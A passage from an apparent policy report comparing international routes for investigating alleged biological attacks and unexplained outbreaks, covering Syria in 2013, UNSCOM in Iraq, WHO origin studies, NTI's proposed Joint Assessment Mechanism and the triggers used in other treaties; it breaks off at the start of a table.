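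The Egyptian general Esmat Ezz chaired the UN inquiry and later the group that wrote the Guidelines and Procedures. When the group wrote the provisions on neighbouring countries and unverified samples, he already had first-hand experience of their limits.

Investigators can sometimes reach a firm conclusion without visiting the site. After the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, the OPCW (2017) decided against sending its fact-finding team to the town. The team only had to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, and the OPCW judged that the facts were already clear enough that a visit wasn't worth the security risk. The Syrian government had supplied information and materials. This approach is less suited to biological cases, because identifying the agent may not show that there was an attack.

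### Syria in 2013

In Syria the host government asked for an investigation and then spent months arguing about its scope. On 19 March 2013 an apparent gas attack killed people at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. The government blamed rebels and asked UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to investigate. France and the United Kingdom soon reported other incidents, including one in Homs in December 2012, and the United States later submitted reports too.

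Ban announced an investigation on 21 March. Syria wanted it limited to Khan al-Assal, while Ban wanted his team to examine the other reports as well. He could include them in the inquiry without Syria's agreement, but he needed that agreement to send anyone to the sites. An advance party waited in Cyprus during April while the two sides exchanged letters.

Syria could argue that it had asked for help with one attack and that hostile governments were using its request to open its territory. Ban could reply that a host should not be able to limit an investigation to the incident that incriminated its enemies. The guidelines favour Ban's position, because under them any member state may report an attack and hosts should not refuse an investigation, but he had no means of making Syria comply.

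In late July Ban's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, and the team's leader, Åke Sellström, travelled to Damascus. The government then accepted visits to three places, including Khan al-Assal. The team arrived on 18 August, about five months after the request. A delay of that length could ruin a biological investigation. Patients would have recovered or died, and antibodies in a survivor's blood might still show an infection but could seldom show when or how it happened.

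On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs a short drive from the inspectors' hotel. The inspectors already had their equipment in the country, but the July agreement did not cover Ghouta, so they needed new permission. Kane returned to Damascus, and the government agreed on 25 August. The inspectors also needed the cooperation of the opposition forces that held the area. When the team went in on 26 August, snipers fired on its convoy.

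Syria agreed to this visit in four days, after taking months to agree to the first ones, probably mainly because of political pressure. The attack had killed very many people, the United States was considering air strikes, and refusing would have looked like an admission of guilt. It also helped that the inspectors were already in Syria, so the government could not argue that a team would take time to assemble.

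The team's report on Ghouta, dated 13 September in Al-Bab's *Syria and chemical weapons*, confirmed the use of sarin. The inspectors returned to Syria later that month and completed their work in December. They examined seven alleged attacks, of which Jakob and colleagues count four as confirmed, including Ghouta. The team had a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, and it did not name those responsible.

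After the Ghouta attack, under pressure from Russia and the United States, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its chemical arsenal. By joining, it consented in advance to international inspection, and the OPCW took over investigations from the Secretary-General. A similar change would not be possible after a biological attack, because the BWC has no inspectorate for a state to admit.

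Ban called for a review of the mission in December 2013, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*. Jakob and colleagues report that the review stressed the importance of the host's willingness to cooperate. The Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations* (2026) recommends that planners assume every future mission will face "non-permissive" conditions, in which the team cannot count on information, security or access.

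### Iraq and compulsory access

Only a binding Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter can compel a state to accept an investigation without its consent. The Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and it can then impose measures such as sanctions or authorise force.

The Council used this power to open Iraq's biological weapons programme to inspection. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition had driven it out by the end of February 1991. Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of a formal ceasefire. It required Iraq to agree unconditionally to give up its biological and chemical weapons under international supervision, and to declare what it held within 15 days. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose.

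The Secretary-General's Mechanism gives the host state an important power to choose which sites investigators visit. It can agree to one town and refuse another. Under resolution 687, Iraq had no right to limit inspections to the places it had declared. When it obstructed the inspectors anyway, the Security Council adopted resolution 707 in August 1991, demanding immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to sites, records and equipment.

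Iraq formally accepted resolution 687 on 6 April, so in a narrow sense it consented, but it had little choice. It had just lost a war, foreign troops were still on its territory, and the Council would lift the embargo on its oil exports only after Iraq had disarmed. The resolution would have bound Iraq even without its acceptance, because the Council had acted under Chapter VII.

These conditions rarely occur together. Iraq had invaded a neighbour and been defeated, and no permanent member was prepared to protect it. The vote was twelve in favour, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. In 1995, Dorn identified only two main cases in which the Council had used its enforcement powers: Korea from 1950 and Iraq from 1990. An unexplained outbreak, or even a well-documented report of a biological attack, would probably not produce the same unity.

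Compulsory access also did not make Iraq tell the truth. Iraq first declared it had no biological weapons. When the first biological inspectors arrived in August 1991, it admitted only to military research, which it described as defensive. When inspectors visited al-Hakam, Iraq's main production plant, Iraqi officials told them the plant made animal feed. In July 1992 Iraq kept another UNSCOM team out of the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad for more than two weeks.

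Trade records helped expose the programme. Jakob and colleagues recount that inspectors noticed Iraq had imported unusually large amounts of culture media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraq could not convincingly explain where the media had gone. According to Dorn, UNSCOM also had photographs from American U-2 aircraft and intelligence from governments. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of al-Hakam in 1996.

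UNSCOM took more than four years to establish the basic facts, even though it had far stronger powers than a Secretary-General's team would have. It could return to the same sites, compare officials' answers over time and follow up purchases with foreign suppliers. A team that visited al-Hakam only once might well have reported that it was a feed plant.

The Council's unity did not last. Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in 1998, and inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British air strikes. Inspectors returned only in November 2002, after further Council pressure and an American threat of war.

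A state protected by a permanent member of the Council can avoid even a much milder demand. In April 2017, after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a draft resolution calling on Syria to cooperate with investigations. In 1995, Dorn proposed that the Secretary-General should eventually have authority to inspect in certain types of dispute even if the host state refused. He thought either the Council or a treaty could grant this authority. The Council's permanent members would be unlikely to approve a standing power that could apply to them, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

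## Outbreaks of unknown origin

Investigators need a mandate as well as permission to enter the country. When an outbreak merely looks unusual, no one is clearly responsible for finding out where the disease came from. Governments have no basis for reporting weapons use to the Secretary-General or a treaty breach to the Security Council. WHO can ask about the outbreak but has no right of entry.

WHO is also in an awkward political position. *A Better Way to Detect the Origins of a Pandemic* (Kane and Yassif, 2022) argues that its member states are most comfortable when it deals with natural outbreaks, and that nobody knows how far it would go in investigating an accident or an attack. Angela Kane negotiated access to Syria for the UN in 2013, and she and Yassif now work with NTI, which has proposed a new body for such investigations. Their point about WHO is fair, because WHO relies on governments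 to report the next outbreak promptly and so has good reason not to treat a health ministry as a suspect.

### Forty cases near a laboratory

A hypothetical case shows what each route offers. Within two weeks, forty people in a town in State A develop an unusual pneumonia caused by a virus new to local doctors. Many of them live near a civilian laboratory that studies respiratory viruses. Neighbouring State B learns of the cases from the press and suspects that the virus escaped from the laboratory by accident. State B has no evidence of an attack and no patients of its own. Both states are members of the UN and parties to the BWC and the IHR.

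State B can pass the reports to WHO, which may already have seen them. A cluster like this could become an international emergency, so WHO would probably have to ask State A for verification, and State A would have 24 hours to respond. It could satisfy the request for the time being by answering that forty patients are in hospital, that no health workers have fallen ill and that tests are continuing. State A could then decline WHO's offer of help. If it accepted, its own officials would lead the work and decide whether anyone looked at the laboratory's freezers or its staff's medical records.

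Under Article V of the BWC, State B could call a consultative meeting without submitting any evidence. But it would have to explain what an accident at a civilian laboratory has to do with a treaty on weapons, and other governments would probably take the request as a hint that the laboratory was not civilian. The formal meeting might not open until day 60, after most of the patients had recovered or died. At the meeting, State A would only have to give its own account of events. State B could not file a complaint under Article VI, because it has not found a breach.

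The Security Council has the widest mandate. If the suspicion is causing friction between the two states, the Council could investigate under Article 34 of the UN Charter without anyone alleging a breach. NTI overlooks Article 34 when it writes that there is "at present no channel" for events that fall between the mandates of WHO and the Secretary-General, but it is nearly right in practice. State B would need nine votes and no veto for an inquiry into forty cases of pneumonia, at a stage when most Council members would want to leave the matter to WHO.

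The Secretary-General's Mechanism is closed, because nobody is reporting the use of a weapon and State B has nothing to support such a report.

State A could also invite outside visitors. Jakob and colleagues recount that Georgia did so after Russia accused it of weapons work at a laboratory in Tbilisi. They consider such voluntary visits unsuitable for an allegation as serious as weapons use, but State B's suspicion is less serious. Even so, visitors who arrived weeks later could not rule out an accident unless the laboratory gave them access to its records and stored samples.

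### The same outbreak with signs of a release

Suppose the facts are the same, except that a newspaper in State A publishes photographs of a spraying device that police found at the town's bus station, along with a leaked report that the device carried the same virus as the patients.

State B, or any other UN member, can now report possible weapons use to the Secretary-General without naming a culprit. Photographs and a leaked document may not be enough to start an investigation, so the Secretary-General's office might first ask State B for clarification, and other governments could add what they know. An investigation team would still need State A's permission to enter. State A could object that its police were already investigating a crime and that foreign experts would interfere.

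State A's duties to WHO stay the same, but WHO could support the Secretary-General's team. Jakob and colleagues note that the UN has signed memorandums of understanding about the mechanism with WHO and with the World Organisation for Animal Health.

State B could more easily justify a meeting under Article V of the BWC. A complaint under Article VI would still be difficult, because a sprayer at a bus station does not show that a government was responsible. The Security Council could treat the release as a threat to peace and require State A to admit investigators, subject to the same vote as before.

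The table sets out both versions of the case.

| | WHO | BWC Article V | Security Council | Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Anyone can alert WHO | Any BWC member | Any UN member can raise the matter, though the Council needs no request | Any UN member |
| Who decides | WHO | Nobody: the depositaries must call the meeting | The Council, by nine votes and no veto | The Secretary-General |
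| Evidence threshold | An event that may be an international emergency | None | None under Article 34, "all possible evidence" for a BWC complaint | Sufficient, conclusive and credible information, with no set minimum |
| Deadline | 24 hours for State A to respond | 30 days for the informal meeting, 60 for the formal one | None | 24 hours to decide and 48 more to send a team, "if possible" |
| Host consent to entry | Needed | Needed, and the meeting has no inspectors | Needed unless the Council requires access under Chapter VII | Needed |
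| Suspected accident | Open, for information only | Open, for discussion only | Open in law, unlikely in practice | Closed |
| Signs of deliberate release | Open, for information only | Open, for discussion only | Open, with a stronger case | Open |

State A still controls its border, but State B can now use the Secretary-General's route because State A's police found the sprayer and a newspaper published the result. If State A had kept the discovery quiet, State B would still think it was dealing with an accident and could not use that route.

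### WHO's guidance on origin studies

In either version, State A's own scientists are best placed to find the source. WHO (2024) launched a framework for investigating the origins of new pathogens on 4 September 2024, with support from SAGO, its advisory group on the subject. Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO and SAGO Publish Global Framework for Investigating Pathogen Origins* (2024) reports that WHO called it the first unified, structured approach.

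A *Public health round-up* in WHO's *Bulletin* describes the framework's six areas of study. The first covers early investigation of cases to establish how people were exposed and the pathogen's characteristics. Another covers genomic studies, which trace how the pathogen evolved and spread. In the invented case, State A would begin by asking the first patients where they had worked and travelled and which animals they had handled. Later it would compare the virus with known strains, ideally including those in the laboratory's collection.

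The framework is guidance for states and gives WHO no new power to carry out the studies itself. State B could use it as a list of reasonable questions, but State A would not have to answer them. The framework's stated aims are to halt transmission and to reduce the spread of disease from animals to people. They do not include investigating deliberate release, so once the sprayer was found, it would be up to the police or the Secretary-General to investigate who had used it.

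SAGO's work on COVID-19 shows how much an investigation depends on the host country's records. In its first report, in June 2022, the group said it lacked the data to assess a possible laboratory route, according to an earlier *Public health round-up*. Its 27 members then reviewed published research, fieldwork and unpublished data over three years. Their 2025 report found that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but they could not rule out a laboratory incident because key information, particularly from China, was still missing. WHO's Director-General could only appeal for it again, according to a later *Public health round-up*.

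### The Joint Assessment Mechanism

NTI wants the UN to set up a new body, the Joint Assessment Mechanism, for outbreaks of unknown origin. The idea grew out of an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020. *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif et al., 2020) describes the exercise, which NTI had written before COVID-19 appeared. In the scenario, travellers from a fictional country called Aplea die of an influenza virus that shows signs of engineering. Researchers trace the virus to a state laboratory, which Aplea says is part of an epidemic preparedness programme. Former laboratory workers then help to prove that the laboratory is a weapons facility and that the virus escaped by accident. More than 50 million people die.

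The existing routes to an investigation would not work for most of Aplea's outbreak. The Secretary-General would have no mandate even at the end, because an accidental escape is not weapons use. The laboratory does breach the BWC, but nobody can show this until the workers come forward. The participants, mostly current or former senior officials and health experts, noted that no international institution had the authority to gather security-related information early in such an event. NTI's staff drew up the proposal afterwards, and the participants did not endorse it.

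NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism*, a white paper whose current text dates from November 2023 or later, proposes a mechanism within the Office of the UN Secretary-General. Its mandate would be to "establish the facts regarding the origins of an unusual outbreak", which requires neither an allegation nor a theory about the cause. A small permanent team would combine health data from WHO and governments with satellite images, scientific publications, financial transactions and social media. Once activated, the mechanism could also send experts from an international roster to the site, using existing UN and WHO transport, security and laboratories.

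WHO would normally investigate first. *SARS-CoV-2*, a paper on international investigation under WHO or the BWC, also treats a WHO inquiry as the first step. A liaison officer employed by WHO would work inside the new unit, as NTI explained when it announced the white paper. If the outbreak turned out to be natural, WHO would take the case back. If the evidence pointed to an attack, a UN member could report it under the existing Secretary-General's Mechanism. If no state was willing to report it, the case would go no further, as happens now.

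For an accident, the white paper provides only that the Secretary-General will make a "contextual decision" about what to do next. This omission is surprising because the present system makes no provision for accidents, and the scenario that inspired the proposal ended with one.

### Who could activate it

The Secretary-General would choose whether to activate the mechanism, and no set of facts would require it. NTI gives two examples. In one, WHO asks for help with an international emergency whose origin it cannot explain or suspects was not natural. In the other, the Secretary-General acts on personal initiative. NTI does not present this as a full list, but neither example involves a request from a state. State B could write to the Secretary-General about the forty cases, but it would not have the standing it has when it reports weapons use.

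Cameron and colleagues wanted a lower bar for launching an investigation than the one for the Secretary-General's Mechanism, so that coordination between agencies could not delay a launch in an emergency. They also wanted the bar to be high enough to prevent "frivolous investigations", but did not specify what would count as frivolous. The white paper drops the requirement that a state formally allege weapons use, and does not replace it with an evidence threshold. The proposed mechanism would deal with "high-consequence" events, a term NTI does not define. An outbreak of forty cases might be too small, or it might qualify because the virus was new and likely to spread.

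The Secretary-General would therefore have to judge which requests are frivolous. That is probably enough protection against them, since nobody else could start an inquiry, but it does little to stop a Secretary-General from leaving the mechanism unused to avoid offending a powerful government. Under the 1989 guidelines, the Secretary-General should at least tell a state that has reported an attack why no team is going, but NTI proposes no such duty here.

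NTI's headline figure for speed is 48 hours, counted from when the UN authorises an assessment, but there is no time limit for the authorisation itself. NTI also acknowledges in its white paper that forming a team and getting it safely into the field would probably take weeks at least. WHO would often have people there already, so in many cases the mechanism would mainly help WHO find new information about the source.

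The proposal assumes that the host state will cooperate. NTI accepts that a successful assessment depends on this cooperation and calls for incentives and international norms to encourage it, but lists how to create them as an open question. Kane and Yassif call it a "core challenge".

Korol's *Identifying Outbreak Origins* shows how important the assumption is through a fictional case based on another NTI exercise. A secret weapons programme in a country called Manria causes an outbreak in its rival, Andoriban. Manria hacks into Andoriban's disease databases to hide the source, and WHO does not declare an emergency until 75 days after the pathogen's discovery. Korol then imagines the same events with the mechanism in place. Its analysts notice signs of a threat early, the Secretary-General activates the mechanism, and inspectors go to the suspected laboratory, where they find the weapons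 programme. Korol does not explain why a government that had tried so hard to hide its programme would let the inspectors in.

If Manria refused to let investigators in, the mechanism would have to work from a distance. Satellite images can show that a laboratory exists, and financial records may show what equipment it bought, but neither shows which viruses it keeps. One participant in the 2020 exercise said that in a crisis, investigators had to go in and "see what is in the freezer".

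Several participants in Munich suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol as a model that could ease the problem. States that join this agreement allow nuclear inspectors to visit a wide range of sites at short notice. A group of states adopted it voluntarily from 1997 and then pressed others to join. The participants were thinking of transparency in biological research, but a similar agreement could give outbreak investigators consent in advance. It would help most with states that have little to hide, and other governments would learn something about the rest from their refusal to join. NTI has called for research on adapting the protocol but has not made it part of the mechanism.

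Even without such an agreement, NTI's proposal would let State B take its suspicion to the Secretary-General without accusing State A of an attack, and would give an international team a mandate to investigate whether the virus came from the laboratory. State A could still refuse to let that team visit.

### Support, money and overlap

The mechanism was still a proposal in 2026. On its undated project page, NTI says it is working with international partners to develop the mechanism. NTI has presented the idea to diplomats in Vienna, Geneva and New York, where Austria's UN ambassador hosted a discussion in November 2023. The white paper leaves open how to win governments' support.

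The General Assembly could set up the mechanism by a vote, or the Secretary-General could create it without one. NTI thinks the second option is more feasible in the current political climate and would make the mechanism easier to adapt. But it would also give the mechanism a weaker foundation, because the next Secretary-General could close a unit that a predecessor had created alone. The existing Secretary-General's Mechanism, by contrast, has the backing of the Assembly and the Security Council. China wants to confine that mechanism to alleged use by states, and would be unlikely to welcome a second one with a wider mandate and a lower threshold for investigating.

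NTI supports its case by stating that no BWC member has ever complained to the Security Council. This was true when Kane and Yassif made the same point in July 2022, but Russia filed a complaint that October. The error only slightly weakens NTI's argument, because no investigation followed.

Under the plan, WHO would supply health data to a unit that examines satellite images and financial records for signs of weapons work. A government that knew this might tell WHO less, although NTI expects the mechanism to protect WHO by taking over the questions most likely to anger governments. The risk would depend largely on whether WHO passed on only published data or also what health ministries had told it in confidence, which the white paper does not settle.

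The white paper gives no estimate of the cost. It proposes to save money by borrowing staff and equipment and having UN peacekeeping missions or field offices in the region provide logistics. Permanent analysts would still need salaries, even in years without a suspicious outbreak. NTI also wants "significantly more resources" for the existing Secretary-General's Mechanism, so the proposal and the existing mechanism could compete for money from the same governments.

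Governments would also want to know what benefits their money would bring. Korol argues that finding the origin sooner would speed up vaccine development, but this is doubtful as a general rule, since developers in 2020 worked from the published genome of the COVID-19 virus without knowing where it came from. It could be true if the source was a laboratory that had already studied treatments for the pathogen, a possibility that participants in the Munich exercise raised. Cameron and colleagues expect the unit's existence to deter attacks, but it would be less of a deterrent to a government that can refuse it entry.

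A UN working group on biological risks already does part of the work. Secretary-General António Guterres set it up in August 2020, and UNODA and WHO lead it jointly. According to UNODA's *About the UN BioRisk Working Group (UN-BRWG)*, the group has written guidance for UN bodies on responding to deliberate attacks, tested that guidance in an exercise for directors and started a pilot staff exchange. It is now improving the UN's operating procedures for biological emergencies. The group coordinates agencies but has no power to investigate an outbreak.

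NTI responds to the charge of duplication by saying that the mechanism need not be an entirely new organisation and would mainly link WHO with the Secretary-General's investigators. But the working group already does much of this. The better argument for a separate unit is that nobody at the UN has the specific job of analysing evidence about an outbreak's origin before anyone makes an allegation. A Secretary-General could give the working group that job at lower cost, but WHO would then be jointly in charge of the security questions that NTI wants to keep away from it.

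## Automatic triggers and the forms they have taken

Experts and diplomats have tried at least twice to write an automatic trigger for biological events. In 1989, experts considered one for the Guidelines and Procedures but settled for recommendations. Between 1995 and 2001, BWC members negotiated a protocol under which some investigations would have gone ahead unless a majority stopped them, but the protocol never took effect. Working triggers of this kind exist for chemical weapons, human rights and air accidents.

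### The "obligatory consequence" of 1989

The six experts argued mainly about how to get information from the site of an alleged attack in time. According to the 1989 United Nations report, they could not separate this from two other questions: whether they could define conditions that would make an on-site investigation an "obligatory consequence", and how to get states to commit as strongly as possible to receiving investigators while respecting the states' sovereign rights.

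The experts left it to the Secretary-General to judge whether an investigation was warranted. They did not write a list of conditions or a duty to investigate any case that met them, both of which an automatic trigger would have needed.

Part of the reason was legal. The General Assembly had asked only for "further technical guidelines and procedures", and the experts could not bind the Secretary-General or any government. There was also a scientific problem, which a stronger mandate would not have solved. Finding a nerve agent in a patient's blood would be a workable trigger for a chemical investigation, because nerve agents do not occur in nature. But anthrax and plague do, so a trigger based on finding them would set off investigations of ordinary outbreaks.

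The experts also knew that a binding rule might come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which diplomats in Geneva were then negotiating. The group discussed the draft on "numerous occasions". The treaty included a strong trigger, but only for chemical weapons.

### The five launch rules of the draft protocol

A special conference of BWC members set up the Ad Hoc Group in 1994 to negotiate a binding protocol. The group began work in 1995, and from 1997 it used a draft known as the rolling text, with disputed wording in square brackets. How investigations would be launched was among the most disputed parts. In the February 2000 draft, one version required two thirds or three quarters of an Executive Council to approve an investigation of a facility. Another let the investigation proceed unless three quarters voted against it. The bracketed options for the decision deadline were 12, 36 and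 96 hours.

Under that draft, the accuser and the accused could both take part in the Executive Council's discussion, but neither could vote. The Security Council's practice is weak on this point.

In March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a 210-page compromise. According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, it would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with about 250 staff and an Executive Council of 51 states. Tóth used different voting rules for different requests rather than choosing one of the rival rules for all of them. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) describes these rules in detail. The last column of the table shows the votes needed if all 51 members voted.

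| Request | Rule | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged weapons use on the requesting state's territory | Launch unless three quarters block it | 39 to stop |
| Alleged weapons use on another state's territory | Launch unless a simple majority blocks it | 26 to stop |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Launch unless two thirds block it | 34 to stop |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Launch only if a simple majority approves | 26 to approve |
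| Suspicious facility | Launch only if a simple majority approves | 26 to approve |

The trigger was strongest for a state that wanted investigators on its own territory. Such a state had already consented and could invite foreign experts without a protocol, though the protocol would give it a trained team and a report that others might believe. The trigger was weaker for requests to investigate another country, when a government is most likely to need it. But Tóth's gradation protected states from unwelcome investigations based on weak evidence, and without it he would probably have had no compromise to offer.

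The rules for alleged use abroad and for outbreaks abroad would nearly always have given the same result, although they look like opposites. Both counted only members "present and voting", which in diplomatic practice normally leaves out abstentions. If 15 members supported an investigation, 12 opposed it and 24 abstained, it would go ahead under either rule. If 15 opposed it and 12 supported it, it would fail under either. The results would differ only if the vote was tied or the Council did not vote.

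Leaving out abstentions also weakened the three-quarter rule. Suppose 18 members voted to stop an investigation, five voted to let it continue and 28 abstained. The 18 would be 78 per cent of the votes counted, enough to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires three quarters of all members, so opponents in a council of the same size would need 39 votes.

Before any vote, the organisation's Director-General would have checked that the request contained the required information, such as roughly when and where the suspicious activity took place. Investigators would have given at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival. A field team would have reached the affected area within 48 hours and could have stayed for 30 days. In a facility investigation, the host would have had to provide access within 108 hours of being notified, and the investigation could have lasted 84 hours.

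These deadlines were less strict than they look, because the host had "the right to make the final decision" on the nature and extent of access. It could refuse to let a team take samples inside a facility, although it was supposed to offer other ways of showing compliance with the treaty. If a field team found evidence pointing to a particular laboratory, somebody had to submit a new request and win the vote for a facility investigation.

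Tóth's text also contained a trigger that required no suspicion or accusation. The organisation would have made between 60 and 90 visits a year to declared facilities chosen at random. These visits would have been of little use in tracing an outbreak, because they were meant to build confidence in declarations, and the host would have had 14 days' notice and control over what the visitors saw.

### Natural outbreaks

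The February 2000 draft excluded natural outbreaks from investigation on the ground that they "do not pose a compliance concern". A state that suspected otherwise had to submit detailed evidence that the outbreak was not natural and was directly related to activities the BWC prohibits. The Executive Council could not authorise an investigation without a basis for both claims. Delegates had not agreed whether that basis had to be "convincing" or only "sufficient". The state where the outbreak occurred had the right to present evidence that the cause was natural.

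Pearson and colleagues note that Tóth kept this part of the text almost unchanged, including a provision that reports from the mass media alone did not count as evidence. A government with only newspaper reports of a strange illness in a neighbouring country would therefore have failed at the first step, although WHO can start asking questions based on the same reports.

The exclusion makes sense as a limit on the treaty's scope, but it is circular as a triggering rule, because an investigation is often needed to find out whether an outbreak is natural. In the case of the forty patients near a civilian laboratory, State B would have had to show that the outbreak was not natural before anyone could look for the cause. Even good evidence of an accidental leak would not have been enough. The protocol would have helped State B only after the spraying device was found, when it could have reported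 alleged use. The investigation would then have gone ahead unless a majority stopped it.

In *Investigating Disease Outbreaks under a Protocol to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, the microbiologist Wheelis (2000) thought it impossible to list features that would automatically make an outbreak suspicious, so a checklist could not replace the Council's judgement. Thousands of outbreaks occur every year among people, animals and plants. Some have features that suggest an unnatural cause, such as the narrow corridor of anthrax cases downwind of the military site in Sverdlovsk. But experts can weigh the same features differently, and politics may influence them. Wheelis also expected most or all suspicious outbreaks to turn out to be natural.

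Two cases from 1993 illustrate his point. An intestinal illness among Karen insurgents in Burma looked suspicious mainly because people had found balloons and parachutes that might have delivered it. A medical checklist would have missed this evidence because it was not a feature of the disease. The other case, a lung disease caused by a hantavirus, appeared in the United States with several highly suspicious features. Wheelis thought that if a protocol had been in force, another state would probably have requested an investigation, and the United States would not have welcomed one while its own health officials were at work.

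Wheelis's argument counts against a fully automatic trigger, in which a set of symptoms or a certain number of cases would launch an investigation. It does not rule out a "launch unless blocked" rule, which he called a "strong red light", because under that rule a state makes the first judgement and the others can overrule it. He worried that this rule would let nuisance requests through, while the opposite rule could block investigations of outbreaks that were truly suspicious but controversial.

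He also noticed that only states could request an investigation, so epidemiologists who became convinced that an outbreak was deliberate could only tell the organisation that had sent them. If that was WHO, its procedures at the time prevented it from officially releasing information without the host's approval. Any trigger based on evidence would therefore have depended on whether the people who held the evidence were free to share it.

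### The end of the protocol talks

*Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the negotiating session on Tóth's text ended on 11 May 2001 with applause and some sense of accomplishment. In July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. One overarching concern was "the inherent difficulty of crafting a mechanism" suited to biological weapons (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The United States argued that the protocol would not catch a determined violator and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The group worked by consensus, so one government's refusal was enough to end the talks.

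The objection had some substance, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and can destroy a small culture in the days between notice and access. But these problems do more to weaken routine visits as proof of compliance than to weaken investigations of an alleged attack, where there may be patients to examine. The United States objected to the whole system, and its objections seem to have had little to do with the five voting rules, so the failure is weak evidence of whether states would accept such rules on their own.

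Opinion is divided on whether to try again to negotiate a protocol. UNIDIR's 2022 study of biological verification observed that some BWC members treat the value of a similar protocol as "virtually an article of faith" and questioned whether they are right. The Ad Hoc Group's talks could still formally resume, because members set up the present Working Group without prejudice to the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, according to the BWC Working Group draft report of 2025.

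### Launching on request

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection is stronger than anything in Tóth's text. Any member may request one at any place in another member's territory. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection and needs a three-quarter majority to do so, which is 31 of its 41 members, so the inspection proceeds if 11 members abstain or stay away. The Council's deliberations may not delay the process, and the team can arrive 12 hours after the inspected state receives the request.

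The treaty also says that each member "shall permit" the inspection and must provide access within the requested site, although it may shield sensitive installations and information that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Afterwards the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost. No member has requested such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

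The Moscow Mechanism has a weaker legal basis and a much longer record. It belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, which agreed on it in Moscow in 1991 to address human rights and democracy. A state can send an expert mission to another state with the support of nine others if it considers the threat to OSCE commitments particularly serious. In less serious cases, it first asks the other state to invite experts. If that state has not done so within ten days, the requesting state needs the support of only five others. A mission does not require a council vote, so the other member states cannot block it.

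States have used the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism more than a dozen times. In 2018, 16 states started an inquiry into abuses in the Russian republic of Chechnya, and in March 2022, 45 started one into violations of humanitarian law during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Participating states have promised to cooperate and to admit missions, but this is a political commitment, not a legal one, and some have broken it. Russia did not cooperate in 2018, so the rapporteur had to work from outside the country with witnesses and documents. He could still report within weeks because people who have fled can describe torture or unlawful detention. Such witnesses would be much less helpful in establishing which viruses a laboratory stores.

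### A compulsory vote on instrument readings

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a worldwide network of seismic, underwater, infrasound and radionuclide stations. All members receive the network's measurements, a shared source of data that biological investigators lack. A state may base a request for an on-site inspection on these data, on information from its own technical means such as satellites, or on both.

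The negotiators kept a vote, even though an explosion detected by many stations might seem an ideal automatic trigger. The Executive Council must decide on a request within 96 hours, and the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members approve, so 29 votes in favour and none against would not be enough. The deadline means that the Executive Council cannot leave a request undecided, as the Security Council can with a complaint, but it can still refuse the inspection.

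Once an inspection begins, the team reports on its progress within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all the Council's members votes to end it. This rule guards against a repeat of 2017, when a single veto blocked renewal of the Syria inquiry.

On-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never been used, because the treaty is not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and several, including China and the United States, have not ratified it. The treaty's monitoring stations recorded all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but no state could request an inspection. The preparatory organisation for the treaty has tested inspection methods only in exercises, including a large one in Jordan in 2014.

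### Accidents that start their own investigation

Civil aviation comes closest to a fully automatic trigger. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, requires the state where an accident occurs to open an investigation, without a request from another state or a vote by a council. The annex defines an accident by its results: death or serious injury to someone on or near the aircraft, major damage to the aircraft, or its disappearance. The state must also notify other states closely connected to the flight, such as those where the airline is based and where the aircraft was built, and each may send an accredited representative to take part.

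States follow this procedure routinely. It is easier to accept because the host runs the investigation unless it chooses to delegate it, so the trigger does not force the host to let an outside body take charge. It also helps that the annex limits the investigation's purpose to preventing future accidents and leaves blame and liability to others.

Both features cause trouble when a government may be responsible. After Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, Iran had the duty to investigate and therefore led an inquiry into the conduct of its own armed forces. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, found the resulting report inadequate. The investigation into the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine went better in this respect, because Ukraine delegated it to the Netherlands, the country with the most victims. Even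 so, fighting kept the Dutch investigators from working at the crash site for months.

An equivalent rule for outbreaks would oblige State A to investigate the forty cases and to let affected states send representatives. This would go further than the IHR, which give a neighbouring state no right to take part in another country's outbreak investigation. However, while there is little doubt that a plane crash is an accident, the triggering event for an outbreak would be harder to define, because forty cases of pneumonia may be an unusual cluster or the result of a bad winter.

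### Which part is automatic

A rule can make any of four things automatic: the duty to report an event, the duty to decide on a request, the launch of an investigation, and access to the territory. States have often accepted one of these but refused the next.

| Rule | Duty to report | Duty to decide | Launch | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
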